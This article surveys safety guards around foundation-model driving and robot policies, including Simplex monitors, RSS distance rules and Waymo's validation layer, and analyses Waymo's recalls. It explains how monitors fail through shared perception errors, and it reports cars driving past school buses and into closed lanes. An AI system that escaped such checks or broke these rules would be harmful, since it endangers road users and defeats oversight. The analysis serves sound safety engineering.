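# Conventional safety layers around foundation-model driving and robot policies

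## How a guard around a learned policy works

A learned policy is a trained model that turns sensor input into actions or a planned path for a vehicle or robot. Many developers now build these policies by adapting a backbone, a large pretrained model that already handles images and text. They usually also put a guard between the policy and the motors. A guard is a mechanism outside the policy, such as a check on the planned path, an emergency brake or a limit on how hard a joint may push. A conventional guard is built from rules, physics or certified hardware.

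Engineers worked out the basic design of guards long before backbones existed, for aircraft and other control systems that also had components too complicated to verify. But a policy built on a backbone has knowledge and habits that nobody on the driving or robotics team put there. A company's guard design is some evidence of how far it relies on that inherited knowledge and those habits.

### From backbone to policy

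Vision-language-action (VLA) models are policies that take images and an instruction and output actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes three parts that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder turns each camera image into a sequence of numerical features. A language model processes those features together with the written instruction. An action decoder turns the result into commands for the machine.

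Decoders differ in how they produce actions. Google DeepMind's RT-2 divides each control signal into bins and treats every bin as a token, so the model generates movements the same way it generates words. The robot policy π0 starts from random noise and transforms it into a smooth segment of motion, which better suits fast, dexterous work. A driving policy typically outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point.

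Training goes in stages. Pretraining on web text and captioned images comes first, and then developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, many of which people record by operating robots remotely. One shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million of them from 22 kinds of robot. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

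L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

Here aₜ is the action the demonstrator took at step t, o≤ₜ is everything the sensors had recorded up to that moment, l is the instruction, and π_θ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. E is an average over the demonstrations. The policy scores well when it does what the demonstrator did.

Developers often freeze the visual encoder during this stage, or change it only lightly, to keep what it has learned. Inherited behaviour, meaning the knowledge, habits and safety training that a policy keeps from its backbone, is therefore partly intended. Li and colleagues credit the backbone with factual knowledge, common sense and the ability to follow instructions. They note that it also brings the biases and misinformation of web data and the known weaknesses of language models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's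 safety training.

Many backbones are trained to refuse harmful requests, but nothing in the formula above preserves that training. Chat models refuse in text, whereas a robot policy outputs motion and learns mostly from demonstrations of people carrying out instructions. A policy might therefore retain the knowledge that bleach is poisonous but stop acting on it. This is an inference from the training objective, not a measurement, and mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data might well change the result.

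Some errors come from the driving data rather than the backbone. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued in investor slides that end-to-end driving models, which are trained as one system from sensor input to driving output, learn to prefer common but incorrect behavior over rare but correct behavior. In its example, most drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, so a model that predicts what a human would do learns to do the same. Mobileye sells a competing design and so has an interest in making this argument, but the argument does follow from the models' training objective. A guard treats a bad command the same way whether it originated in the web data or the driving data.

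### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for containing a component that nobody can verify is the Simplex architecture. It comes from Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who described it in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

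In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting routine with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The system runs the fast routine, prevents it from adding or deleting items, and then does a quick check that the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast routine overruns its deadline, the slow routine sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore always correct, no matter who wrote the fast routine.

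Control is harder to check than sorting, because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine. One cycle of the control loop works as follows.

1. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out what state that command would leave the machine in.
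3. If the simple, trusted controller could recover from that state, the machine executes the command. It gets the benefit of the doubt.
4. If recovery would be in question, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over as the fallback.
5. When the machine is safely back inside the recoverable region, the monitor may return control to the high-performance controller.

The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to prevent a collision. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 50 m to stop if its fallback can brake at 4 m/s². If a wall stands in the road, the monitor has to switch at least 50 m before it, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. At 40 m, the fallback can no longer stop the car in time.

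Most of the engineering goes into working out the recoverable region. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex around neural networks on two machines and needed a different method for each. One was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that has to stay upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its physics is simple enough for Lyapunov analysis, a classical method that yields a set of states from which the trusted controller provably returns to balance. The other was a small rover with a camera and a lidar. Nobody can write down equations that cover every hazard a rover may meet, so they used a safety envelope, a set of limits on things like speed and distance to obstacles, which is practical but weaker than a proof.

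The learned policy and its guard also need protection from each other. Neural networks typically run on large, general-purpose operating systems with unpredictable delays and many openings for attackers. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the network in one virtual machine and the monitor, trusted controller and sensing in another, both on the same chip. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and count a late command as a fault, just like a wrong one.

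Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft, while a secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. In this design, the complex controller must not use any ability that would take the machine outside that range, so a weak fallback forces the machine to operate conservatively.

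Sha also points to an autopilot certified at the highest level of the aviation software standard that follows commands from a guidance system certified two levels lower. An integrity level of this sort grades how reliable a safety function must be. The arrangement is acceptable because the safety argument does not rest on the guidance system. Safety engineers say the guidance system carries little safety credit, meaning that little of the safety argument depends on it working correctly. Similarly, a learned policy inside a Simplex design may perform very well, but the safety argument does not depend on it doing so.

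### What a guard can do to a command

A guard can reject a plan or command, modify a command, cap force or speed, or stop the machine.

A veto rejects the whole proposal, so another plan or the fallback has to replace it. The method suits driving, where a policy proposes several seconds of movement at once and a checker can examine the whole plan before the car follows it.

A guard that modifies commands keeps as much of each command as possible. In the most common version, the guard computes the nearest command that satisfies a mathematical constraint, often one written as a control barrier function, and sends that to the motors. If a policy commands an arm to move towards a table edge at an unsafe speed, the arm still moves towards the edge, but more slowly. Engineers call this kind of guard a safety filter, though some use the name for any monitor with a fallback.

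A cap is a cruder guard that sets a fixed limit on how hard the arm can push or how fast the rover can drive, whatever the policy commands and whatever is in front of the machine. It does not control where the machine goes. It needs no prediction or camera because it reads only the sensors in the machine's own joints or wheels, so it keeps working when every other sensor has failed.

The usual last resort is to stop the machine, which works only if the machine is safe when still. A slow rover usually is, but the pole of Nesti and colleagues' pendulum falls when the power is cut, so the fallback has to be a second controller that can balance it. A car in the fast lane of a motorway is somewhere between these two cases.

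Guards that overrule a policy can also get in the way of its training. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, with Sha among the co-authors, point out that once a guard replaces an action, what the machine does no longer depends on what the policy proposed. Many different bad proposals lead to the same outcome, and the policy learns little about which of them was worse. Their alternative is a mixture:

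executed action = (1 − λ) · learned action + λ · safe action

The trusted controller's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 1 as risk increases. If the policy wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the trusted controller wants to brake at 4 m/s², then λ = 0.5 gives gentle braking at 1 m/s². The mixture starts to act before the system reaches the boundary, whereas a hard switch acts only at the boundary. The tests used simulated control tasks and a physical cart that balances a pole, which are much simpler than driving a car in traffic.

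### A rule in full: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Driving has a well-known example of a guard's rule that anyone can check by hand. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on behalf of Mobileye. They wanted to turn the legal duty of care, the obligation to act with reasonable caution towards others, into formulas. RSS formalises five rules of common sense, among them not to cut in recklessly and to take care where visibility is poor. The plainest is not to hit the car ahead, and for two cars driving in the same direction it comes down to a minimum gap:

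d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The symbols have these meanings:

- d_min is the smallest safe gap, measured from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, the gap counts as zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
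- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car commits itself to afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

The formula assumes that the front car brakes at the maximum rate, b_max, while the rear car, which has not reacted yet, is still speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time. The third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

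Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car accelerates to 21 m/s and covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m. It then brakes at b_min and stops after 441/8 ≈ 55.1 m. The front car brakes at b_max and stops after 400/16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m, or about two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

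A gap smaller than d_min is dangerous in the sense of RSS, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a until ρ has passed, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. If the cars start with a safe gap, the gap must become unsafe before they can collide, and at the moment it does, there is still exactly enough room for the proper response. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops in time and waits for one, and the same argument then applies again. With several cars around, the guard calculates the limit for each one separately and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) rebuilt the model in a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, and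 proved that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

RSS has the same structure as Simplex. The minimum safe distance is the boundary of the recoverable region, and the proper response is the fallback. It does not matter how the planner arrived at its command, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that RSS does not depend on how a developer implements the driving.

The proof holds only under its assumptions, which enter through the parameters. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than 8 m/s² and the guarantee no longer holds. Setting b_max to infinity would cover this case by treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, but the gap in the example would grow to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that setting because traffic could not flow. In the original example, a car guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 needs a gap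 of only 12.8 m. If a wet road halves both cars' braking, the gap becomes 70.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since choosing them amounts to deciding how much risk is reasonable. Under the chosen values, RSS guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, but another vehicle can still hit it, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway.

Mobileye now runs RSS alongside a lot of learned software. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as core safety principles that the system does not need to learn, in a design where sensing, planning and acting each have their own AI models. The company has since told investors that it trains its planner by self-play reinforcement learning, in which simulated road users practise against one another. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes an additional vision-language model that interprets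 unusual scenes and advises the planner but does not output trajectories. A faster system handles safety-critical control under what the company calls "formal safety layers". These are presumably RSS or a descendant of it, though the announcement does not use the name.

### A guard needs to see the car ahead

The front car's speed in the formula and the actual gap to compare with d_min both come from perception. If perception misses the car altogether, the guard has no gap to check and won't stop the planner from accelerating into a lane that appears empty. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to cars the system has detected.

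Smaller errors are also dangerous. Suppose the front car in the example is doing 10 m/s but the sensors report 20. The guard then accepts a gap of 40.4 m, although the formula gives 59.1 m for the true speed. Or suppose the system detects a stationary car only at 30 m. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 10 m in the half second before it brakes and another 25 m even when braking at 8 m/s², so it hits the car, and no rule applied at that point can prevent the collision.

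In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, an essay republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, Mobileye acknowledges that a perception glitch can cause an accident even when RSS handles the decisions. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, wrote in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that even detecting and classifying objects, the most basic building block of a self-driving system, is challenging.

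To reduce the chance of missing an object, Mobileye splits perception into two redundant subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. It reasons that the chance of both missing an object is the product of their separate chances. If each misses one critical object in 10,000, both miss one in 100 million. This holds only if the failures are independent. If the radar and lidar subsystem misses a tenth of the objects that the cameras miss, the figure is one in 100,000, a thousand times worse. Using different kinds of sensor makes shared failures less likely, but the size of that reduction has to be measured.

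The same worry applies to the policy and its guard. A guard that relies on the policy's own perception of the road will miss the same things, which is a reason to give it separate sensors, or at least to keep sensing on the protected side of the system, as Nesti and colleagues did. The amount of information a guard needs also matters. A force cap needs a reading from a joint, whereas a check on a whole trajectory needs an accurate description of everything nearby, and much of that description now usually comes from neural networks too.

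### Three meanings of trust

"Trust" in a policy can mean at least three things, so a guard does not necessarily show that its builders distrust the policy.

It may mean that the policy usually performs well. Averages such as the mean time between failures measure this, and a policy can score well on them by driving a lot and rarely crashing. Boeing presumably believed that the 777's normal controller usually performed well, since it let that controller fly the aircraft.

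It may instead mean that someone can demonstrate the policy's safety to the standard the task requires. Good average performance is not enough to demonstrate this. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a high mean time between failures critical but not sufficient. They also ask the developer to rule out unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

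The 2017 RSS paper gives a statistical reason not to rely on test mileage alone. Suppose a system has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour of driving, and a company tests it for 1/p hours. The chance of seeing no such accident is at least e⁻², about 14 per cent, and for rare events it is closer to 37 per cent. The company therefore cannot use a clean record of that length to distinguish the system from a perfect one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatality per million hours and want machines to be a thousand times better, which at 30 miles an hour means about 30 billion miles of testing. They add that testing must start again after any change to the planning software. That is too strict when engineers can show that a change is minor, but this is hard to show after retraining a neural network, which can change all of its parameters at once. In a later essay,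 *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that adding data and computing power is too slow a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. Both men run a company that sells the alternative, which does not affect the arithmetic, although the thousandfold target is their choice.

Most conventional guards help meet this demand to demonstrate safety. A braking formula is far easier to prove things about than a network with billions of parameters, so engineers base the safety argument on the formula. They can do this without thinking the network drives badly.

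The remaining meaning is that the policy correctly judges what would hurt someone and acts on that judgement. Inheritance from the backbone matters most here, and the guards described so far help least. RSS and force caps address physical safety, which means avoiding collisions, excessive force, falls and loss of control. Semantic safety depends on what objects and instructions mean. A robot arm can pour bleach into a glass of juice slowly, gently and without touching anybody, so a guard that checks only speeds and distances would not detect a fault. A rule against this would require knowledge of what bleach is, which the backbone has but the braking formula does not include.

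Mobileye's current design places some trust in a vision-language model's understanding, letting it interpret confusing scenes and advise the planner. But the design keeps generative models out of the safety loop, so nobody has to prove that the advice is good.

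## Waymo: the EMMA research model and the validation layer on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has described two systems that draw on Google's multimodal model Gemini, and people often confuse them. EMMA, which Waymo published in October 2024, is a research model that plans a car's path from camera images and does not drive Waymo's taxis. In the system used in the taxis, the Gemini-trained component has a smaller role, and what Waymo calls the validation layer checks each path the driving model proposes.

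### EMMA

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, tried to make a general-purpose model drive with almost no specialised parts. They fine-tuned a small version of Gemini on driving logs to compute

O_trajectory = G(T_intent, T_ego, V)

Here G is the fine-tuned model, V is video from cameras all around the car, T_intent is an instruction from the navigation system such as "turn left", and T_ego is a list of the car's recent positions. The output is a list of planned positions for the next few seconds. Everything except the video is plain text, so EMMA writes each planned position as a pair of numbers. Hwang and colleagues chose text over special codes so that the model could reuse as much of its pretraining as possible. Training needed no human labels, because a recorded drive already includes the car's later positions.

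The clearest measurement of what EMMA gains from Gemini comes from nuScenes, a public benchmark with only about six hours of training data. The score is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one over three seconds. When Hwang and colleagues trained the network from random starting values, the error was 0.37 m. Starting from Gemini's weights reduced it by about 14 per cent, to 0.32 m, and further pretraining on Waymo's own driving data reduced it to 0.29 m. But Ego-MLP, a simple network that uses the car's past motion and no images, scored 0.35 m, which suggests that nuScenes is a poor test of scene understanding.

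At a five-second horizon on an internal benchmark, EMMA's error was 0.68 m, compared with 0.63 m for Wayformer, a specialised planner. Gemini's weights alone were not enough for EMMA to beat Wayformer at that horizon. It did so only after pretraining on roughly 203,000 hours of Waymo's driving, which cut its error to 0.61 m. The comparison was uneven because Wayformer received ready-made object positions and maps, while EMMA had only camera input.

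EMMA also shows less expected signs of inheritance from Gemini. It estimated lane positions better, by up to 10 per cent on some measures, when the training text used brackets and punctuation instead of bare strings of numbers, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to Gemini's training on language. Waymo (2024) also showed EMMA yielding to a dog in the road, although nobody had trained it to detect dogs.

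EMMA can also write a short rationale that describes the scene, lists the important objects, predicts their likely behaviour and names a decision, such as keeping the current low speed. Writing the rationale improved planning by 6.7 per cent. Naming the decision alone improved it by 3 per cent, while describing the scene had no effect. Hwang and colleagues found that EMMA planned about equally well when it produced the trajectory before the rationale. A rationale written after the trajectory cannot have influenced it, so treating the text as a safety check would be a mistake.

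EMMA contains nothing else that works as a safety check. On the harder benchmark, it generated up to 24 candidate trajectories and chose the one closest, on average, to all the others. If 20 of the 24 led into a closed lane, this method would almost certainly choose one of those 20.

Hwang and colleagues named three obstacles to using EMMA on the road. It cannot use lidar or radar, it needs more computing power than conventional models, and testing it properly requires expensive simulation of sensor data. Waymo added that EMMA could not process long stretches of video and that its intermediate decisions still needed verification. In the conference talk *Waymo's EMMA*, Hwang (2025) presented the model as a research prototype and reported that it planned worse in rain and at night. The results above are also open-loop, meaning that the model's plans never affected what the cameras recorded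 next. A planned path half a metre from the recorded one would get the same score whether it was harmless or clipped a cyclist.

### The system in Waymo's cars

Around the time of the EMMA paper, Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* introduced a different architecture, the Waymo Foundation Model, which combines the company's own driving models with the general knowledge of vision-language models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described it more fully in December 2025. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that a spokesperson denied the company was responding to bad press.

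1. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are numerical summaries for the later stages.
2. The driving VLM, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, studies the camera images and interprets unusual scenes.
3. The World Decoder receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps, generates trajectories for the car and also generates signals for validating those trajectories.
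4. The validation layer checks the trajectories.

Waymo can train the learned parts end-to-end, because a training signal can pass back from the trajectory through every earlier stage. Unlike EMMA, the design has a readable middle stage with explicit objects, lanes and attributes. Waymo says it keeps this stage partly to validate safety during driving. A program can check whether a trajectory runs through a listed pedestrian much more easily than it can find a pedestrian in a large array of unlabelled numbers.

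The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses distillation, training smaller "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of the large "teacher" models. The students run on board, in an arrangement that mirrors the foundation model. Anything they retain from Gemini has therefore been through fine-tuning on driving data and then distillation. Waymo says that distillation retains the teachers' superior performance, but it has published no test of how much of Gemini's general knowledge survives both steps.

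Waymo illustrates the VLM's contribution with a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so a planner that considers only free space could steer the car past it. The VLM recognises the fire and sends a semantic signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. A minimum-distance rule like Mobileye's would not catch this danger unless it included a special distance for burning vehicles, and the system would still need a way to recognise the fire.

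Waymo does rely on inherited knowledge, at least for rare scenes, but it does not let the VLM control the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the VLM's output as high-level "hints" and calls such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone. These engineering limits don't imply that Waymo doubts the VLM's judgement about what is dangerous. A faster model with better spatial awareness might get a larger role.

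### An AI-based layer with hard limits

The December 2025 account describes the validation layer in one sentence, as separate and rigorous. The longer August 2026 account describes it differently, as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes. The system checks each one against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". If a path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

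An AI-based system can enforce a hard limit if the limit is fixed and only the judgement about whether a path respects it is learned. For example, the rule that a car must not enter a closed lane is simple to write down, but deciding whether scattered cones and a tilted sign amount to a closure calls for a neural network. At the other extreme, checking that a car does not turn more sharply than its tyres can grip takes mostly physics and an estimate of the road surface. Collision checks fall in between, because they combine exact geometry with an uncertain forecast of, for instance, where a cyclist will be in three seconds.

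Alternatively, a network may do the whole check, having learned from examples which trajectories count as violations. "Hard" would then describe how the layer acts on the network's result and would indicate little about how reliable that result is. Waymo's wording is compatible with either design. The layer is not purely conventional, and its rules about physics and law suggest that it is not purely learned either.

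In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained why the company uses a validation layer. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said, and a machine on the road cannot start over after a mistake. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. The August post adds that the decisions of such systems may be hard to understand.

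The argument about consequences is sound, because a car's passenger cannot recover from an error by asking again, as a chatbot's user can. But hallucination is a reason to distrust all learned models, including those that Waymo says are in its validation layer. An AI-based validation layer helps if it tends to fail in different situations from the driving model. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo, with its 15-year head start, over rivals such as Tesla and Wayve that rely more heavily on end-to-end models. Waymo has not published the experiments behind Thirumalai's claim, so outsiders cannot tell how far short those systems fell.

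### Shared errors

The December 2025 account gives some reason to doubt that the validation layer is as independent as Waymo says. The World Decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them, and it relies on the outputs of the sensor fusion encoder and the driving VLM. If the encoder misses a row of cones, the decoder may produce a trajectory through them, along with validation signals that show no problem.

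As with Mobileye's two perception subsystems, a validation layer is much less useful if it fails in the same cases as the driving model. Suppose the layer misses 1 per cent of dangerous trajectories when its errors are unrelated to the model's. If half of all dangerous trajectories came from a perception error that the layer shared, it would miss about half of all dangerous trajectories, or 50 times as many.

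Waymo may well have dealt with this. The validation layer could use the decoder's signals as one input among several and also check trajectories against raw lidar returns, which would show a solid object even if no network had recognised it. A separately trained checker can make different mistakes from the planner even when both receive the same data. The encoder also fuses three kinds of sensor, so a camera blinded by glare need not mislead both the planner and the checker. None of that protects against misinterpretation, where every sensor picks up the cones but the shared model fails to conclude that the lane is closed. A fully duplicated system would be better protected but would cost more. NVIDIA, for example, runs a conventional driving stack in parallel with its learned one.

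The foundation model that powers Waymo's driver is also the basis for the company's Simulator, which generates training and test scenarios, and its Critic, which flags poor driving. Waymo presents the Critic as the answer to the risk of the driver "grading its own homework". But because the Critic comes from the same model, it could share the driver's blind spots. Reports from riders, police and school districts don't have this problem, and Waymo does use feedback from riders and communities.

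Waymo's two accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the layer:

- how often the layer rejects a trajectory, and how often it does so wrongly
- what the car does after a rejection, whether it takes the next-best trajectory, brakes in its lane or pulls over
- how much of the layer is learned, and from what data
- whether the layer has its own sensors, perception or computer
- whether a remote operator's answer can change what the layer will accept.

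The fallback is perhaps the most important detail Waymo omits. Without knowing what the fallback is, outsiders cannot work out how early the validation layer has to act, or whether it acts early enough.

It is also unclear how much safety credit Waymo gives the layer. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before a major software update or a move into a new area, and a Safety Board that helps oversee the decision. Waymo holds that no single metric or method can establish an autonomous vehicle's safety. A pure Simplex argument would rest on the guard and the fallback, whereas Waymo bases its argument on several things, including the driving model's measured performance, known hazards and monitoring. Waymo has to trust the learned policy to some degree, because a policy that performed badly would fail the criteria even with a good guard behind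 it.

### The crash record

Waymo reported in December 2025 that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By autumn 2026 the company had passed 200 million miles and put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on the choice of human benchmark. But the benchmark would have to be very unfair to produce a twentyfold difference, so the record is good evidence that the taxis crash seriously much less often than people do.

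Waymo's driving record is weaker evidence about the validation layer than about the whole system, because it also reflects the company's maps, sensors, driving model, remote staff and choice of roads. A superb driving model with a mediocre validation layer could produce the same record as a mediocre model with a superb layer. The 200 million miles also don't demonstrate the very low failure rates that some engineers want. They are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 30 billion miles that Mobileye's target would require, and Waymo's software kept changing over those miles.

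Crash statistics also omit dangerous driving that happens not to end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo in Georgia. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the company, describes how the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

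Waymo's defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a related fault. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software in some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its signals out. In the first event Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph before continuing past the stop arm.

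Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It told NHTSA that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people had remained fully functional. If so, the physical safety functions were working while the cars broke a rule that depends on the meaning of a school bus's stop arm.

According to Waymo, the cars were already stopping for the bus when a different goal took priority, so the problem does not seem to have been ignorance of the rule. Inheriting the general knowledge about school buses that any large language model has would not have corrected how the car ranked its goals. The recall report does not mention the VLM, so its role in these events, if any, is unknown.

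It is also unknown why the validation layer let these trajectories through. The layer may not have covered school buses at all, since Waymo did not say publicly that it checks traffic laws until August 2026, almost a year later. It may have had the rule but also an exception for making way for priority vehicles. Or it may have relied on the same faulty prediction that the car was in the way. Only the last would be a shared error of perception or prediction. An exception written into both parts would be a shared error in the specification, which separate sensors would not prevent.

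Waymo considered its update sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Robot Report noted that the Austin school district had already counted five violations after Waymo assured it of a fix.

The violations continued in 2026. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally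 during that stop.

Here the car's first reaction was correct, and a person's answer reversed it. The case shows the risk of letting safety layers accept outside advice. If the validation layer received the answer "No" as fact, it had no rule left to enforce. If it had its own evidence of flashing lights, it should have rejected the trajectory, but it either could not do so or failed to.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the 2025 update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

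### Flood water, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo issued four more recalls in 2026 over how its cars drove. It documented the flooding defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and the construction zone defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers and Claims Journal cover the two November recalls.

| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Remedy |
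|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past school buses with active stop signals | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update and more remote assistance |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered and continued in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a software fix to follow |
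| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for people directing traffic | Software update |

In the flood case, on 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to water too deep to cross. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected potentially untraversable water and went ahead at reduced speed. So neither the driving model nor the validation layer responded to the detection by stopping the car. Physics explains why a car loses control in deep water, but a rule to prevent this requires an estimate of the depth, and the validation layer may not have had one.

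In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix missed freeway ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated its software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

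The problem came back after Waymo's August post, which described the layer as checking traffic laws. According to Rivers, the company recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. One of its cars also tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. It said nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes and there had been no collisions.

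These autumn incidents are better evidence about the layer than the school bus recall, because by then Waymo had said publicly what the layer checks. A check on traffic laws ought to stop a car from driving in a closed lane, but it did not in these incidents. The driving model and the layer may both have failed to recognise the closures, or the layer's rules may not cover temporary lane closures. Either way, the layer can be a "hard backstop" only against violations it detects.

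The hand-signal recall involves a task for which Waymo had recommended its VLM. The August post gives a police officer's gestures at a collision site as an example of a scene where vision-language models become crucial. The recall followed a crash in which a car followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. The car seems to have interpreted the gesture correctly but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight. If so, the failure was one of memory, and interpreting gestures better would not fix it.

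A car can also hit someone without breaking any rule that a guard could have enforced at the last moment. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a Santa Monica elementary school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA, which is investigating, says the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. A trajectory check cannot respond to a child the sensors have not yet detected, but it can limit the car's speed near a school at drop-off time. Investigators could reasonably ask whether the car was going slowly enough before the child appeared.

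Recalls show only the bad trajectories that the driving model proposed and the validation layer failed to stop. The layer could have stopped 99.9 per cent of 11,000 bad proposals, or just one of 12, and either would leave the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. Determining which is closer to the truth would require the veto log and the number of lane closures the cars handled correctly.

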